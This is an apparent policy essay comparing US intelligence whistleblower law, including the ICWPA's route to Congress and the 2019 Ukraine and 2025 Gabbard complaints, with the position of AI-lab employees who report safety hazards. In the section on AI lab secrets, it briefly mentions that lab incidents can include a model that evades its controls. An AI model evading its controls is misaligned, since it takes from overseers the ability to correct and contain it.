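# Leaks and protected safety disclosures: lessons from national security whistleblowing for AI labs

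## What separates a leak from a protected disclosure

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law shields an employee from punishment because of its content, its recipient and the way the employee sent it. A leak is a disclosure of secret information to someone not authorised to receive it, whatever the motive. Organisations that depend on secrecy need staff both to report danger and to keep secrets, and these demands conflict when the danger is itself secret. United States intelligence agencies have had formal rules for such cases since 1998, when the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA) set a route for taking complaints involving secret information to Congress. The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI developers or AI labs, now face a similar problem with far fewer rules.

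An imaginary analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, discovers that a classified interception device jams ambulance radios in a nearby city, and that her managers know this and keep the device running. She fears for the patients and wants nothing for herself. She writes one page describing the device and the fault, and considers four people she could send it to.

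An NSA employee can send a document to the agency's own inspector general, who investigates complaints and reports to both the agency head and Congress. Nobody may lawfully dismiss, demote or transfer her for doing so. This rule is in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, a statute that lists the only recipients intelligence staff may approach under its protection.

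The statute's list of recipients includes the congressional intelligence committees and each of their members, but not the rest of Congress, so the analyst's own representative may well not be on it. Even when she writes to a committee member, the statute protects only a "lawful" disclosure, so her protection also depends on whether she followed the rules for handling the classified page.

Suppose she chooses an outside safety group whose engineers understand radio interference better than the inspector general's staff do. None of those engineers is authorised to see the page. Under U.S. criminal law, anyone who knowingly and willfully gives communications-intelligence secrets to an "unauthorized person" faces up to ten years in prison. That term covers anyone, including a reporter, whom the President or a designated agency head has not authorised to receive the secrets. The main difference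 with a reporter is that Congress treats the disclosure as "public" and requires intelligence agencies to report to it every six months on their investigations of such cases.

The analyst's motive is the same in all four cases and does not determine whether any of the disclosures is protected. Congress made this explicit for most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies. Under the general reprisal rule in the U.S. Code, a disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive, even if that motive is resentment. The parallel provision for intelligence staff does not mention motive. An agency might use that omission to argue that motive matters, although protection there also depends on what the employee reasonably believed and whom she told.

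Good intentions do not protect a leaker from conviction either. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, a Congressional Research Service report, found no case of a defendant being acquitted because the public interest justified the leak. Intent does affect the charge. Someone who passes defence secrets to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that this will injure the United States, can face life in prison and sometimes death. Someone who willfully gives them to any other person not entitled to them faces up to ten years. If the secret is information rather than a document, prosecutors must also show that the defendant, whatever their motive, had reason to believe it could injure the country or help a foreign one. In the 2012 case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, the judge reasoned that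 a jury can largely infer this from the fact that the information was classified, at least when the defendant had access to such material.

### Classification and the four tests

Classification is the government's system for marking information as secret. The main rules are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the text of an executive order by President Obama. An official with classification authority must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see the information, a person needs a security clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular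 information. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. An employee who suspects such abuse has the right to challenge the marking through agency procedures without retribution, but this does not include a right to publish the information.

Four tests follow from these rules: what the information shows, who receives it, which route it takes, and how much secret detail is disclosed with it. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (DeVine, 2019) quotes a definition of whistleblowing that covers most of these tests, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The definition requires a lawful disclosure to an authorised recipient by someone who reasonably believes the information is evidence of wrongdoing.

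The content of an intelligence employee's report qualifies if she reasonably believes that it shows a breach of federal law or regulation, abuse of authority, mismanagement, serious waste of public money, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The analyst would rely on the danger standard, which requires no broken law. Her report can qualify even if she turns out to be wrong. For most federal employees, the test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, points out that policy disputes, personal grievances and disagreements with management do not qualify. This boundary is hard to apply because a worried employee will often put an opinion about policy ("this programme is reckless") and a hazard ("this device jams ambulance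 radios") in the same paragraph.

The recipient test involves two kinds of authority, one to hold the secret and one to receive the complaint, so a disclosure can be neither a leak nor protected. It is not a leak if the analyst describes the device in full to a colleague who has the clearance and the need to know. But the statute does not protect that conversation, because the colleague is not on its list of recipients, which covers supervisors, the agency head, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence committees.

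Employees can disclose wrongdoing to a much wider range of recipients when no secret is involved. A federal employee outside the intelligence agencies may take evidence of wrongdoing to anyone, including the press, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. For example, a government meat inspector with unclassified evidence of contamination could call a newspaper and keep her protection if no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

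Route means the channel and the order of steps. For example, before taking an urgent complaint straight to the congressional intelligence committees, an intelligence employee must give notice through the inspector general and follow the agency head's directions on security. The form of the report matters much less. A disclosure doesn't lose protection because an employee made it orally, while off duty, long after the events, or to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing.

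The last test is whether the disclosure contains secret details, and it can change whether the disclosure is protected even when the recipient is the same. When a federal employee outside the intelligence agencies sends Congress classified evidence of wrongdoing, the law protects the employee only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the evidence and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Intelligence staff who testify in a colleague's case lose their protection if they unlawfully disclose classified information while testifying.

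Agencies can limit how much secret detail they share. The executive order directs them to use a classified addendum, whenever practicable, when only a small part of a document is secret. In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head or designee may authorise disclosure to people without clearances, under procedures designed to minimise the information shared and the number of recipients. The analyst cannot authorise this herself, even in an emergency. With authorisation, the ambulance service could be told which radio channels to avoid without being told why.

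### What AI labs keep secret

An AI lab's secrets are mostly trade secrets: business information that has value because it is secret and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The most sensitive are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it and can remove the lab's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. Training methods, meaning the choice of data, the algorithms and the many small decisions that make a training run succeed, are harder to guard because employees can remember them. Labs also keep details of their infrastructure secret, since a description of a data centre's defences is useful to anyone planning to break in.

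Governments share part of this interest in secrecy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president has directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. The argument for secrecy is strongest for model weights and security arrangements, because disclosing them helps thieves and tells the public almost nothing about whether the lab is behaving well.

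Unreleased capabilities are a harder case. If a lab finds that a model still in testing can write working attack code, a regulator has good reason to know about the finding, but an attacker could use the exact prompts that produce the code. Incidents, such as a break-in or a model that evades its controls, also involve both information regulators have reason to know and details attackers could use. The details of a flaw deserve protection until engineers fix it. After that, much of the remaining secrecy may only spare the lab embarrassment.

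*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, including safety and security practices and testing before release. It recommends whistleblower protections as one way for the public to learn more than companies choose to publish.

Many safety reports could leave out dangerous material. An employee can report that a lab skipped a promised safety test by giving the name of the test, the promise and the release date. The detail test should therefore be easier to meet at an AI lab than at an intelligence agency, where the alleged wrong is often the secret programme itself.

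### Two ways to get it wrong

Any system that sorts disclosures will sometimes punish a legitimate report and sometimes excuse a harmful leak. If a lab protects only reports to its own legal department, it can dismiss an engineer who finds a real hazard, hears nothing back for two months and takes the evidence to an outside evaluator, an organisation that labs let examine their models or safety practices. If the lab instead protects any disclosure to any evaluator, that engineer is protected, but so is one with a thin safety worry who sends an evaluator the complete training recipe over an ordinary email account. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, reported that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 over an alleged disclosure to an outside safety organisation.

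The trade-off arises because whoever judges a disclosure cannot always tell which kind it is. Wherever they draw the line, they will misjudge some doubtful cases, and moving it only changes which ones. Somebody can investigate a leaked secret, but there may be no trace when an employee sees a colleague dismissed and decides to say nothing about a hazard. An organisation that counts only the errors it can see will therefore probably become stricter over time.

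Strict rules do not reliably keep information secret, though. DeVine's reasoning about the intelligence agencies is that employees who trust the official process are arguably more likely to use it, and that the process also protects classified information. Employees who distrust it may stay silent or go outside. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who gave classified documents to the media in 2013, said that official channels offered no protection to someone with his status. Congress did not give intelligence contractors specific protection against reprisal until 2018. Snowden's account of his own conduct is weak evidence that better rules would have kept him within official channels, and DeVine's point is argued rather than measured. Still, it suggests that the trade-off could change if the channels did. A recipient who can hold secrets safely and act on complaints could reduce both errors.

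### How far the comparison with companies holds

National security agencies and AI labs both hold information that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and in both, the people best placed to notice a danger are insiders who have promised secrecy. The four tests can be applied to a lab employee's report as easily as to the analyst's, but the institutions that would apply them are mostly missing for AI labs.

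Classification law does not cover a company's own secrets, because the executive order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab decides what is confidential through its policies and contracts, and it need not describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The order bans secrecy to avoid embarrassment and provides a procedure for challenging a marking, but neither rule applies to a company's label. Employees benefit in one way, because a company's "confidential" stamp does not by itself carry the criminal penalties that protect classified information, although the law can punish theft of trade secrets.

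A company also has no built-in inspector general. It may appoint an internal investigator, but that person normally depends on the management whose conduct is in question. Congress can summon a lab's executives to a hearing, but no congressional committee oversees the labs and has a standing role in receiving secret complaints from their staff, as the intelligence committees do for the NSA. In most US states, a private employer may also dismiss an employee at will, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract rules out the particular reason. A dismissed lab employee therefore has to find a rule that covers her case, whereas a rule written for the analyst's situation already forbids her agency to dismiss her for reporting to the inspector general.

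The reprisal statute for intelligence agencies also covers their contractors' employees, and lets them report to the head of the contracting company, the inspector general or the intelligence committees. As worded, it would cover staff at an AI lab with an NSA contract who report that a federal rule has been broken or that the public is in specific danger. The directive that DiMolfetta described also calls for deeper partnerships between agencies and AI companies, so the statute may come to cover more lab employees.

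## How an intelligence employee takes a secret complaint to Congress

Before 1998, an intelligence employee who wanted to tell Congress about secret wrongdoing could ask her managers for permission or approach the congressional intelligence committees without it. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), described employees who were unsure how to make such a disclosure. Some feared reprisal whichever route they chose, and few were willing to try either.

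The committee's members and staff gathered evidence by talking to junior and mid-level officers, some of them at CIA field stations, and to psychologists who worked for the agencies. Porter Goss, the committee's chairman, asked officers what would encourage them to report serious problems. They all wanted a protected path through the inspectors general of their own agencies. They worried about punishment by managers, but they also disliked "breaking ranks" and wanted protection from the unofficial harm that colleagues can do to a career.

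This is weak evidence of how much information Congress was missing. The committee gave no count of the complaints that employees had kept to themselves, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made one. Congress formally found only that the risk of reprisal employees perceived "may have impaired the flow of information" to the committees. In its cost estimate for the bill, the Congressional Budget Office expected only a slight increase in complaints. Still, the committees had good reason to worry about even a few missing reports because, as DeVine points out, secrecy leaves Congress with few other ways to learn about such problems.

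### The dispute over who controls secrets

Until 1996, the agencies and the committees had an unwritten understanding. Managers might discourage staff from approaching the committees directly, but as far as the House committee knew, they did not punish those who did. Under the CIA's nondisclosure agreement, employees could report unlawful or improper activities directly to the committees if they followed the rules for handling secrets.

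A 1996 Justice Department legal opinion upset this arrangement. Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, had been accused of disclosing secrets to a member of the House committee without authorisation. The Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the CIA and the wider group of intelligence agencies, had appointed a panel to consider whether Nuccio should have access to especially sensitive intelligence. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that no Act of Congress could give lower-ranking officials a right to pass national security information to a member of Congress without official permission. They reasoned that the President, as commander in chief, head of the executive branch and the country's sole representative in foreign relations, must have final control over who receives such information, including in Congress.

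The Senate responded in 1997 with a provision directing the President to tell executive branch employees that no law prohibited them from giving classified evidence of wrongdoing to the appropriate oversight committee or to their own representatives. The administration called the provision unconstitutional and threatened a veto, and House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a non-binding statement. In March 1998 the Senate passed a modified version of the original provision by 93 votes to 1, and the administration again threatened a veto.

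Goss wanted a route that the administration could accept. He first proposed that the agencies adopt one by regulation, but the White House rejected the proposal in April 1998. In July the CIA issued a similar regulation, but it covered only CIA staff and let the Director stop a complaint from reaching Congress. Meanwhile, Goss had introduced a bill under which a complaint would go through an inspector general and the agency head to the committees. The original bill also acknowledged that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional circumstances, a power that became known as the "holdback".

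The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), testimony to the House committee in May, gave the administration's view that the Senate bill was unconstitutional and the House bill was constitutional. The Senate bill took away the President's opportunity to decide how, when and under what circumstances Congress received certain secrets, while the House bill allowed for that decision. Randolph Moss, who testified for the department, argued that anyone who decides to disclose a secret must act on the President's authority and answer to the President, which a subordinate with a personal right to disclose would not do.

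Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Congressional Research Service, answered that the framers made the President commander in chief so that he could repel sudden attacks and keep the military under civilian control. Fisher found no evidence that they meant to deny Congress information about wrongdoing in the agencies. The President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed extends to laws that limit his own part in running the executive branch. The disagreement was therefore over whether control of national security information is one of the President's exclusive powers or one he shares with Congress, a question the courts had never settled.

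The administration also had practical arguments. The CIA's general counsel warned that an employee might reveal a covert action that the President had disclosed only to a few congressional leaders, or alert the suspect in an espionage investigation. A State Department lawyer recalled Henry Kissinger's secret negotiations with China, which a leak could have ruined. The committee found such examples compelling. They are good reasons to delay or edit some disclosures, but weaker reasons to let the head of the agency that the complaint is about decide which ones.

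The committee removed the holdback because members feared that acknowledging it in law would weaken Congress's position. Agency heads worried about an especially sensitive disclosure would have to raise their concerns with the committee in person, as they already did. The committee kept the route through the agency head, which it took from the Inspector General Act of 1978. Under that law, inspectors general send reports of serious problems to the agency head, who passes them to Congress with comments. The Senate had explained in 1978 that this arrangement would "neither accept nor reject" any view of the President's privilege to withhold information. The new Act followed the same compromise, setting the route for complaints but leaving open what would happen if a President objected.

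In the statement that the U.S. Congress published with the final text, the negotiators agreed that the new procedure was "not the exclusive process" for reaching Congress, so that the older direct approaches could continue. They also corrected the House committee's report, which had recorded that administration witnesses called the holdback a constitutional imperative. The corrected sentence recorded only that the witnesses had strongly supported it.

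The Act became law on 20 October 1998, but the argument continued. In a later letter opposing another whistleblower bill, the Justice Department repeated Moss's reasoning almost word for word. In testimony to another House committee, *The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2009*, Fisher (2009) again argued that Congress needs access to national security information to do its constitutional work.

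### Who may file, and about what

The U.S. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* let employees of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and three other named intelligence agencies file complaints with the inspector general responsible for their agency. It also covered any agency that the President designated as mainly an intelligence body, and the staff of these agencies' contractors. Since Congress created the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) in 2010, staff and contractors of any of the 18 intelligence organisations have been able to file with the ICIG instead. Former employees may now file too, if the complaint concerns their time in the job.

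DeVine notes that the Act makes no provision for members of the armed forces who work at an intelligence agency. A separate military statute protects them from reprisal when they complain to Congress, but it sets out no procedure for protecting the secrets in their complaints.

A complaint must concern an "urgent concern", which can be any of the following:

- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operations of an intelligence activity. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count.
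- A false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding of information from Congress, on an important fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity.
- A reprisal, or a threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

An employee can report as a violation that interceptions of an ally's telephone calls continued after the order authorising them expired, but her belief that the United States should not intercept those calls is a policy disagreement. The exclusion for policy disagreements applies only to complaints about how intelligence activities are run, so an employee can report that her agency lied to the committees about a programme even when the programme itself is politically disputed.

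Congress did not define "serious" or "flagrant", so the inspector general has considerable discretion in deciding whether a complaint is an "urgent concern". Since 2022, nobody else in the executive branch has had authority to make that decision.

The original definition also required that the problem involve classified information. In December 2022, Congress dropped this condition and required instead that the problem be a matter of national security. Title 5 of the U.S. Code still has the old wording in its main text, with the amendment in a note underneath, because Congress reorganised that part of the Code in the same month. According to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which prepares the Code, amendments that Congress passed while the reorganisation was pending apply to the reorganised sections.

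The definition of urgent concern is narrower in one respect than the reprisal rule, which protects an employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who reports asbestos in an NSA office could meet the danger standard but would struggle to show a national security problem in an intelligence activity. The analyst who found that an interception device was jamming ambulance radios has an easier case, because the fault is in how the device operates.

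### When the inspector general finds the complaint credible

Suppose the analyst sends her page to the ICIG on Monday 1 March 2027. She could have used the NSA's inspector general, but that office acts for the Defense Department's inspector general and has seven days to pass a complaint up, a step she avoids by writing to the ICIG. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of the statute that governs the ICIG, sets out the current procedure. The complaint must be in writing, but if the employee can only give it orally, the ICIG must write it down.

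The ICIG has 14 days to judge whether the complaint appears credible. Since December 2024, that period has begun when the employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress. In this example, the analyst confirms this to the ICIG's staff on Friday 5 March, so the period runs from then rather than from 1 March. If 5 March counts as the first day, the ICIG must decide by Thursday 18 March.

The House committee had proposed 60 days, but the Act as passed allowed 14 days from receipt of the complaint, so the employee could work out the deadline herself. The count now starts when she confirms, which lets an inspector general separate employees who want Congress to know from those who only want an investigation. However, an employee who doesn't know she has to confirm may wait while no deadline is running. She could easily make this mistake if she relied on the Office of the Director of National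 Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, which counts the 14 days from receipt.

The House committee intended the credibility test to be only a limited check of the allegations as the employee had made them. It would probably be enough for the ICIG to confirm that the device exists, that it transmits on or near the ambulance channels and that managers knew of the fault. The ICIG would not need to prove that the device jams ambulance radios. The ICIG has direct access to the relevant records, and nobody may refuse access merely because of their classification level.

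The Director of National Intelligence may stop an ICIG investigation or review when that is necessary to protect vital national security interests, but must then send the committees the reasons within seven days. The statute does not make clear whether a credibility check counts as a review that the Director could stop.

In the first version of the story, the ICIG finds the complaint credible on 18 March and sends it to the Director the same day. The Director has seven calendar days to forward it to the intelligence committees, so they should have it by Thursday 25 March, 24 days after the analyst first wrote. The Director may attach comments, for example that the fault is minor or that engineers have already fixed it, but Congress gave the Director no express power to edit or withhold the complaint. The ICIG must notify the analyst of each action within three days.

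A complaint that goes through another inspector general can take longer if it creates a conflict of interest for the agency head, for example by accusing them of wrongdoing. The agency head must then return it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a defence agency, to the Secretary of Defense as well. Each of them has seven days to forward it. The delay is a reasonable tradeoff for taking the complaint away from the person it accuses, but the agency head decides whether a conflict exists.

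A more serious problem arises if the Director does not forward the complaint. The employee may go directly to the committees if the inspector general does not find her complaint credible or does not send it to the agency head accurately. The analyst's complaint meets neither condition, because the ICIG found it credible and sent it accurately. DeVine recounts that an acting Director held back a credible complaint in 2019.

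The House committee seems to have intended a broader rule. It wrote in its report that an employee could go to the committees directly if her complaint did not reach Congress or reached it inaccurately, and that she alone would judge whether the version Congress received was accurate. The negotiators adopted that report as the Act's legislative history. The analyst's lawyer could therefore argue for the broader reading, but would have to explain why Congress enacted narrower words.

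### When the inspector general does not find it credible

Now suppose the analyst's managers persuade the ICIG's staff that the radio faults began before anyone installed the device. On 18 March the ICIG decides that the complaint does not appear credible, and tells the analyst by Sunday 21 March.

She may still take the complaint to either or both committees. On Monday 22 March she gives the ICIG a statement of her complaint and a notice that she intends to contact the committees, and the ICIG passes both to the Director. The House committee intended to let employees do this anonymously, but a complaint about a device that few people know of may identify its author.

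She must then get the Director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely, and follow them. If the instructions arrive on Monday 29 March and direct her to meet cleared staff in a secure room, she might deliver the complaint on 30 March, only five days later than if the ICIG had believed her.

However, Congress set no deadline for the Director's instructions, so if the Director never replies, the procedure never allows the analyst to go ahead without them. The Director has authority only over how she contacts the committees, but can in practice stop her from using the procedure by not answering. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's finding that "no basis in law exists for requiring prior authorization" of such disclosures to the committees. She could instead approach the committees directly, an older practice that the negotiators meant to preserve, but she would then be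 relying on Congress's side of a constitutional argument that no court has decided.

Without instructions, the employee may tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint with the ICIG and on what date, but not what the complaint contains. The committee can then ask the ICIG and the Director what became of it, which is probably her best protection against a long silence.

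Delay by the inspector general is a separate risk. Under the 1998 wording, an employee could go to the committees if the inspector general "does not transmit" her complaint, which plainly covered an inspector general who did nothing. Under the current wording, she can go to them if the inspector general "does not find credible" the complaint. The analyst could argue that an inspector general who has made no finding has not found her complaint credible. That seems the better reading, but the 1998 wording was clearer.

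### What the Act leaves out

Despite its title, the original Act contained no new ban on reprisal and no remedy for it. If someone suffered a reprisal for complaining to an inspector general, and other laws already prohibited that reprisal, the Act made it a separate urgent concern. If the NSA had demoted the analyst under the 1998 rules, she could have used the Act to tell the committees about the demotion by filing a second complaint with the same inspector general, on the same timetable. The committees could have questioned the agency, but the Act gave nobody the power to restore her to her job.

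Perry (2014), in *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, judged that the 1998 Act gave less protection than either a 2012 presidential directive or a 2014 statute, both of which expressly prohibit reprisal. The Act's negotiators had agreed that employees should not suffer reprisal for reporting wrongdoing to the committees, but they said so only in their explanatory statement, which had no legal force of its own. The House committee nevertheless predicted that the new procedure would "reduce, if not eliminate, the fears of reprisal" that led employees to make unauthorised approaches. This was optimistic, because the procedure offered little help to an employee who did suffer reprisal.

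The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 already gave most other federal employees a way to challenge reprisal themselves, but it excludes the main intelligence agencies by name. Perry's comparison of the two laws shows how much that exclusion matters.

| | Whistleblower Protection Act | ICWPA as passed in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Most federal employees, but not staff of the CIA, FBI, NSA and other intelligence agencies | Intelligence employees and contractors' staff |
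| Main purpose | Protection against reprisal | A secure route to the intelligence committees |
| What an employee can do about reprisal | Bring a claim against the agency before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases | Report the reprisal to the committees through the same procedure |
| Available remedies | Return to the former position, back pay and compensation for foreseeable losses | None |
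| Access to the courts | Appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | None |

The Act also bars judicial review of what an inspector general or agency head does under the procedure, so the analyst cannot ask a judge to overturn a finding that her complaint is not credible, enforce the 14-day or seven-day deadline, or order the Director to issue instructions. In practice only Congress can enforce the timetable, through hearings, budgets and pressure on officials. Congress may have preferred this to having judges examine secret complaints. But the committees can press only for complaints they have heard about, and an official who blocks a complaint may also be keeping them from learning that it exists.

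The Act does not protect an employee who goes to the press. Perry found that none of the three measures he compared would protect her from retaliation or prosecution for doing so. This is true even if the inspector general misses the deadline, the Director never replies and the ambulance radios are still failing.

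## Complaints that were held back from Congress

In two cases since 2019, an intelligence employee used the legal process for sending a complaint to Congress through the Intelligence Community Inspector General, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence held it up. The 2019 complaint concerned President Trump. The acting Director withheld it because Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an "urgent concern". In 2022 Congress changed the law so that only an inspector general could decide whether a complaint was an urgent concern. In 2025 a complaint about Director Tulsi Gabbard was held up for almost eight months, pending security instructions that only she could give.

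### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 25 July 2019 Trump spoke by phone with Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine. On 12 August an intelligence employee who had not heard the call filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG. White House officials had told the employee that Trump pressed Zelenskyy to investigate Joe Biden, a potential rival in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter. The employee also wrote that officials had tried to restrict access to the record of the call by moving it to a computer system reserved for especially sensitive intelligence.

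Atkinson used the full 14 days the Act allowed. He found that the complaint raised an urgent concern and appeared credible, and on 26 August he sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire. He reasoned that a request for a foreign government's help with a campaign could break election law and expose the official who made it to counterintelligence risks. He saw some signs that the complainant favoured a rival candidate, but they did not change his finding.

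Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees. Instead, his general counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, whether Maguire had to forward it. On 3 September the office answered that he did not, and Maguire held the complaint back.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's argument

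The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) interprets the wording of the definition then in force. The problem had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" within the Director's authority. The lawyers took "intelligence activity" to mean work that the intelligence agencies themselves carry out, because other national security laws and a long-standing executive order use the phrase that way. The President is not part of the intelligence community as Congress defined it, and a diplomatic call is not an intelligence operation, so a complaint about what he said on the call fell outside the definition, even if it was accurate.

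The lawyers cited court decisions holding that other inspectors general may review how an agency does its job but may not do the job themselves. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court found that the Transportation Department's inspector general had overstepped by taking part in a routine agency investigation. The lawyers reasoned that the ICIG could likewise review how the Director handled his duties on foreign election interference, but could not investigate the interference itself. They accepted that some complaints about outsiders could qualify, such as one about a fraud against an intelligence agency.

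Finally, each stage of the procedure depended on the one before, so the Director had no duty to forward a complaint that was not an urgent concern. The ICIG's letter and the complaint went to the Justice Department's Criminal Division instead.

The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of "intelligence activity" is persuasive, and it fits the 1998 Act, which describes its subject as wrongdoing within the intelligence community. The harder question is who should apply the definition. In 1998 the House committee removed from its bill a power for agency heads to block complaints, but the Office's reasoning let a Director block one anyway by reading the definition more narrowly than the inspector general did.

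### The inspectors general's reply

Atkinson objected in a letter of 17 September 2019. He argued that the complaint fell within the Director's authority, because one of the Director's most important duties was to lead the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign interference in elections.

On 22 October the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which represents inspectors general across the government, backed him. The Washington Times (2019) reported that about 70 of them signed the council's letter, which called the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy" and asked the Justice Department to withdraw or modify it. The signatories warned that employees might stop reporting if they thought others could second-guess an inspector general's decision. Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019) quotes their further objection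 that the opinion undermined the ICIG's independence. They also argued that the alleged misuse of an intelligence computer system was itself an urgent concern.

In a letter of 25 October, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied that the Director's interest in election interference did not make every report of a foreign threat a complaint about an intelligence activity. Atkinson had not relied on the computer allegation, and Maguire had testified that the White House's handling of transcripts was outside his authority. The office read the statute as leaving the ICIG to decide only whether a complaint appeared credible. Neither the ICIG nor the Director had the final say on whether it met the statutory definition, so each had to check for himself. The office added that its opinion did not affect the laws against reprisal.

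This was a good answer to the argument about elections, which would have let employees report almost any foreign threat as an urgent concern, but a poor answer to the worry about deterrence. An employee who is safe from dismissal may still see little point in a complaint that the Director's lawyers can stop. And if each official must check the definition for himself, the Director's view prevails in practice, because the Director forwards the complaint.

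Congress learned of the complaint because the ICIG has a separate power to tell the intelligence committees about disagreements with the Director that affect the ICIG's work. Atkinson wrote to the House committee on 9 September. The talks that followed led Trump to release the complaint, Atkinson's letter and the record of the call later that month. The House impeached Trump over the call, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

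### The criticism that the evidence was second-hand

Gabbard's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reopened the case on 13 April 2026. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), a press release issued with newly declassified interviews, accuses Atkinson of basing his finding on second-hand evidence. He interviewed four people: the complainant, a friend of the complainant who had worked on the 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian election interference, and two character references. None had first-hand knowledge of the call. Atkinson knew a transcript existed but did not ask for it. The complainant did not tell Atkinson's investigators about an earlier approach to Democratic staff on the House committee.

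The failure to ask for the transcript and the complainant's silence about the committee staff are fair criticisms of the inquiry, but they do not show that Atkinson applied the wrong test. The Act gave him 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and it does not require first-hand knowledge. He acknowledged in testimony that he had not investigated whether all the alleged actions took place. The Justice Department's lawyers knew in September 2019 that the account was second-hand, but they based their opinion on the definition of "urgent concern" instead.

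The record of the call supported the complaint's main factual claim. In *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, Klepper (2026) writes that Trump asked Zelenskyy for a "favor", which was to announce an investigation of Democrats including Biden. This did not establish that the request was unlawful, and the Justice Department found no campaign finance violation.

ODNI also accuses Atkinson of ignoring legal guidance when he told the House committee that the complaint existed. The Office of Legal Counsel's October 2019 letter contradicts this, recording that Maguire supported Atkinson's notice to the committees after consulting that office. The Director whose office made the accusation was also by then the subject of a complaint herself.

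### What Congress changed in 2022

An amendment of 15 March 2022 gave the ICIG "sole authority" to determine whether a complaint is a matter of urgent concern. DeVine notes that the same law gave this authority to the inspectors general of the individual intelligence agencies, and treats the change as settling the doubt raised by the Ukraine case. If the ICIG now decides that a complaint qualifies, the Director's lawyers cannot block it by interpreting the definition differently.

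On 23 December 2022 Congress also dropped the requirement that the activity fall within the Director's authority, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack Legal Research's copy of the statute. That removed one of the phrases the Office of Legal Counsel had relied on, but the problem must still relate to an intelligence activity of the federal government. An ICIG who received the Ukraine complaint today could still conclude that a diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity, but that decision would now belong to the ICIG.

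### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The complaint about Gabbard began as a one-page statement that an intelligence employee gave the ICIG's office in mid-April 2025. *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), by the employee's lawyers at the non-profit legal group Whistleblower Aid, says the employee deliberately left out the most tightly restricted intelligence because they did not know who would read the page. The ICIG's investigators then asked for the underlying evidence, and the employee completed the submission on 21 May.

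Between those dates, on 9 May, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office while he continued to report to her. Her press secretary, Olivia Coleman, said Kirk had found intentional politicisation there. Whistleblower Aid did not allege that he handled the complaint, but his presence gave employees reason to doubt that the office was separate from the Director.

Christopher Fox, who became ICIG in October 2025, later outlined the allegations to the intelligence committees. According to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), the employee alleged that distribution of a highly classified intelligence report was restricted for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department.

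On 4 June 2025, 14 days after the employee completed the submission, Tamara Johnson, the acting ICIG, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she found that the allegation about the restricted report did not appear credible. She still could not assess the one about the unreported crime. Whistleblower Aid wrote that the employee learned of the 9 June finding only from Fox's letter, almost eight months later, although the Act requires the ICIG to notify a complainant of each action within three days.

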